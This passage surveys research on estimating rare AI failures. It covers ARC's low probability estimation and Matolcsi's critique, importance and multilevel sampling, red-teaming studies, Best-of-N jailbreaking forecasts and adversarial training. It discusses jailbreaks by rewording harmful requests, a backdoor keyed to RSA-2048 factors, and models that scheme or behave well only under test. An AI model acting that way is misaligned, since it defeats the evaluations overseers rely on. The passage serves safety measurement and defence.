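In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC and contributed to the theory behind the paper, calls it a negative result for ARC's methods. He doubts that the approach can work for realistic questions, such as how likely ChatGPT is to respond to ten random dictionary words with at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". So many unlikely routes lead to that ending that he sees no way to add up their probabilities.

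Matolcsi also argues that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and this correlation is a fact about users. He says ARC's answer is that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows". He finds this reasonable but not much help in predicting ordinary misbehavior, since a model usually probably doesn't know how often it will misbehave. He also says he never worked out exactly what the phrase means in his year at ARC. If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to getting its chance to strike, he doesn't see how low probability estimation would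 help to extract it.

Matolcsi's hardest case is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution testers can construct gives the correct factors an extremely low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would be close to zero. ARC accepts that this case would take a more sophisticated method, which Matolcsi says ARC doesn't yet have. He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal than about treating them as real probabilities.

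### ARC's attempt to beat random sampling

ARC has since given a more specific goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025), "outperforming random sampling when it comes to understanding neural network outputs". Its example is a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

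The underlying conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets a "mechanistic" estimator match the accuracy of random sampling in the same running time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is to deduce behavior from a network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, we can infer by sampling that it usually outputs 1, whereas mechanistic estimation allows conclusions about the other inputs only if the network's structure supports them. This matters for a model that behaves well only in tests, because its test behavior is misleading evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

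The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm calculates the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. It tracks means, covariances and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution.

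In a test on rare events, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its error was below 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000, a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect. It also did better than sampling at estimating ordinary averages, but its advantage shrank in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

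QLD also beat ordinary sampling in 2024, but it first had to run the model on 65,536 inputs, whereas the new algorithm needs no samples. The new algorithm doesn't resolve Matolcsi's objections about trained models and real users. Training creates specific patterns that the algorithm doesn't track, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder inductive step still to come. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal overview published by ARC in 2026, proposes learning the distribution of real inputs from samples and analyzing only the model mechanistically, but says ARC has spent very little time on this. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%, and thinks that if the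 approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) used the technique to estimate how often image classifiers fail, by gradually altering images. Text can't change gradually, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the technique to activations instead.

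Their method starts with a population of activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It scores each vector by how close the target token is to ranking first, discards the lowest scorers, and copies the rest. It then moves the vectors randomly without letting any score fall below the current threshold, and repeats the process until the target token ranks first. The probability estimate is the product of the fractions of vectors kept in each round. The method avoids QLD's recombination step, but its default fitted distribution still treats the rescaled components as independent.

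Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without adjusting the estimates to the true probabilities. Without that adjustment, ITGIS and MHIS often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets. To score those zeros, they designed a loss that stays finite and has a tunable penalty for underestimates. When the loss penalized errors in both directions about equally, their method beat QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat their method, because QLD tends to overestimate.

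So the choice of method depends partly on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. But QLD errs on the side of caution only because of a wrong assumption, and it might not err in the same direction on another model. The comparison is also least reliable for the rarest targets. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the "true" value is based on about four hits in 4.3 billion samples, so its standard error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety guarantees, partly because some of the activations the method explores may not correspond to any possible text.

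### Rare outputs from a single query

The experiments so far vary the input and use greedy decoding. Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and estimate its elicitation probability using importance sampling over outputs. They shift the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then sample answers from this steered version. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If these are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the weight is 0.0001. For the estimator to be unbiased, the sampling procedure must be able to produce every answer the original model could give. Blending in the original model's probabilities ensures this.

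On the five open models from their repeated-sampling test, which have roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and saved the most samples when the behavior was rare. However, the comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples had found no harmful answer, so it doesn't validate the much smaller probabilities that the method sometimes reports. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the automated judge carry over into the estimates. *Rare event analysis of large language models* (Dorman et al., 2026) uses a random walk through complete outputs instead of a steered model, but tests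 it mainly on the readability of children's stories.

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much a query's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, keeping the meaning and adding no jailbreaks. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate such differences, but in ordinary sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer samples.

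For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero with the original wording and 14% with a rewording. The zero may be nearly correct for that wording, or the samples may have missed the harmful answers. Either way, it would be a poor guide to how the model responds when another user words the request differently.

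## Searching for failures through red-teaming and adversarial training

Angell and colleagues did a small search when they picked the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Red-teamers search on a larger scale, and developers can then train the model on the failures found, which is called adversarial training. A search can stop at the first failure, but estimating the probability of failure also requires accounting for the failing inputs that the search missed.

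### Finding one failure or measuring them all

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used the same tool to find failures and to estimate their probability, so its results show how much harder estimation is. The paper tested agents that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's entire training took.

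Falls this rare provide too few examples to learn from, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict failures using data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. This works only if the earlier, weaker versions fail in similar situations to the final one. The researchers drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The search typically found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. For the car, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the search.

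They also used the predictor for importance sampling. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. This 34-fold reduction is large, but far smaller than the reduction for search.

A search needs only one failure, so if the elicitation probability p(x) of every input were known, the fastest search would test the riskiest input repeatedly. An estimate has to account for all the inputs that can fail, so the most precise one would draw inputs from a distribution R(x) proportional to D(x)·√p(x), where D is the original distribution. Under R, an input with four times the risk of another gets only twice the weight relative to D, and every input that can fail can still be drawn.

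### Red-teaming language models

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write half a million questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. Training the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies raised the rate above 40%, although the chatbot was unchanged. The question-writing model had converged on one successful pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

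Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot fails with real users, and the higher one mostly reflects a single weakness. Perez and colleagues advise developers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a type of failure that is rare among generated questions may be more common in deployment. Jones and colleagues later used the same general strategy to write their queries about dangerous substances, so their forecasts for those substances apply to questions that a particular model writes from a particular instruction.

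Human red-teamers miss some kinds of attack too. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. None of the attacks involved writing code, though the models could do so, and Anthropic's researchers knew of a type of attack that worked but was missing from the data.

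The study compared four types of model: a plain one; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful; and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. By an automated harmlessness score, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other types showed no trend with size. But the workers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. The automated score is weaker evidence here because RLHF trained the models to maximize it, and the workers' ratings are noisy, since reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

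*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found, in line with earlier studies, that larger models are not consistently more robust, but that attackers predictably do better with more computing power.

### More attempts at the same requests

One simple way to spend more computing power is to try the same request again. Hughes, Price and colleagues found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts grows predictably:

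−log(share) ≈ a·N^(−b), with constants a and b.

This has the same form as the Gumbel-tail forecast, but it describes a share of a fixed set of requests, not the risk of the riskiest new query.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains where the power law comes from. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average over many requests falls more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the ones with very low θ remain. If there are enough of those, the average follows a power law. Llama 3 8B had no requests with very low θ, since every request succeeded within the attempt budget, and its curve fell faster than any power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law, based mostly on an attack that requires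 access to the model's internals.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that never succeed is then proportional to N^(−α). (The paper comments that a small α means risk grows quickly with more attempts, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

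Suppose 100 attempts all fail for 40% of requests, and the fitted α is 0.4. The share of requests for which 1,000 attempts all fail should then be 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so at least one attempt should succeed for the other 84%. The paper's baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. A request with no success in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the baseline can't predict success for more than 60% of requests, however many attempts are made.

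Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) They also found that testing each request only once can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

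These forecasts extend only tenfold beyond the data and cover the same requests, and the fit may change with different ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a different attack, and a single Beta distribution didn't fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and many never did in 100 attempts, so the analysis needed a separate group with θ = 0. But 100 failed attempts aren't enough to tell whether θ is zero or one in 10,000. The curve levels off if θ is zero, whereas most of those requests will succeed within 20,000 attempts if it is one in 10,000.

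SABER's accuracy is also weak evidence of the Gumbel-tail method's accuracy. SABER depends on the requests with the lowest success probabilities, because they determine how many remain unsuccessful after repeated attempts, whereas the Gumbel-tail method depends on the queries with the highest probabilities. SABER is suited to an attacker who keeps repeating known requests, and the Gumbel-tail method to a large number of new queries.

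### Training on the failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to make failures extremely rare on a simple task. A model wrote story continuations, and they trained a classifier to reject any in which a character gets injured. Contractors then looked for injuries the classifier would let through, first unaided and later with a tool that suggested word changes. GPT-3 paraphrased some of their examples to produce more. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new classifier with the new examples added to its training data.

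Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original. The time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also tended to be milder, although the researchers could still construct blatant ones.

On ordinary stories, the training made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 random continuations, 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two, and one intermediate version missed three. With so few misses, the test was unlikely to detect an improvement. For two misses in 2,447, the same kind of 95% bound as for clean tests puts the true miss rate at no more than about 0.26%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the classifiers' reliability to a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. The doubled search time is a real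 gain against those contractors and tools, but there is no way to convert minutes per failure into a probability of failure in deployment.

Attackers and developers can both increase their computing power, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines how those increases would trade off. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the developer's side using open Pythia models of different sizes, trained to detect spam. It calculates how much computation adversarial training needs to bring a strong automated attack's success rate below 10%. The computation needed grew with model size to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which model size the fit left out. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much computation for adversarial training, compared with ten times as much for pretraining.

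This is encouraging, because defense would take up a smaller share of the budget as models grow. But models of every size faced an attack of the same strength, and detecting spam is much simpler than answering arbitrary requests. Also, when the defender trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target.

### Lowering an estimate instead

Poor transfer from one search method to another is a general problem with adversarial training and one reason why Wu and Hilton want to estimate probabilities. They suggest training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure, though the effect depends on the estimator.

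Training a model to lower an importance sampler's estimate of its failure probability amounts to adversarial training, because only inputs that cause the failure contribute to the estimate. If the sampler finds no such inputs, there is nothing to train on. Conversely, any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if one can calculate how likely each input is under the original distribution and how likely the search is to produce it.

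Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure without an input that causes it. Training to lower an estimate from Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, could push the activations away from combinations that would produce the target output, even if nobody knows which input, if any, would cause those combinations. Wu and Hilton therefore regard lowering an estimate as a generalization of adversarial training. It might work against a trigger that is too well hidden to find, but they haven't tried it. Training could also lower the estimate by making the method's assumptions, such as independence, less accurate, without making the failure less likely.

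*Latent adversarial training* searches for changes to a model's activations, rather than its inputs, that cause bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well despite them. Wu and Hilton note that this can also work when failing inputs are hard to find. But it doesn't produce a probability, and some of the changes may not correspond to any text a user could send.

### Failures too rare to matter

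Jones and colleagues object that optimizing for failures can find ones that would never come up in practice. For example, if a search finds a failing string of ten arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of typing it at random is about one in 10⁴⁷. They also object that a search can miss failures that matter, because it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst input.

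The severity of the first problem depends on who uses the model. An attacker can run the same search and publish the string, and then its probability under random typing no longer matters. Unlike a forecast, a found failure also doesn't depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail. The second problem is harder to answer because an unsuccessful search, unlike a random test that finds no failures, gives no upper bound on the failure rate unless we know how likely the search was to find a failure that exists.

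### Forecasting which search will work better

Forecasts can also help red-teamers decide which model should write their queries. Jones and colleagues imagined a red-teamer with a fixed budget who wants to find the query with the highest elicitation probability. The red-teamer can get many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The researchers took 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, forecast the highest elicitation probability each would reach with the whole budget, and chose the model with the higher forecast.

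Choosing by forecast picked the better model in 63% of 223 combinations of test size, budget and cost. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. The gain is small, partly because the two options often came out nearly equal, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts also tended to overestimate risk more the further they extended. This probably favored Haiku, whose forecasts covered 10 to 100 times as many queries as Sonnet's.
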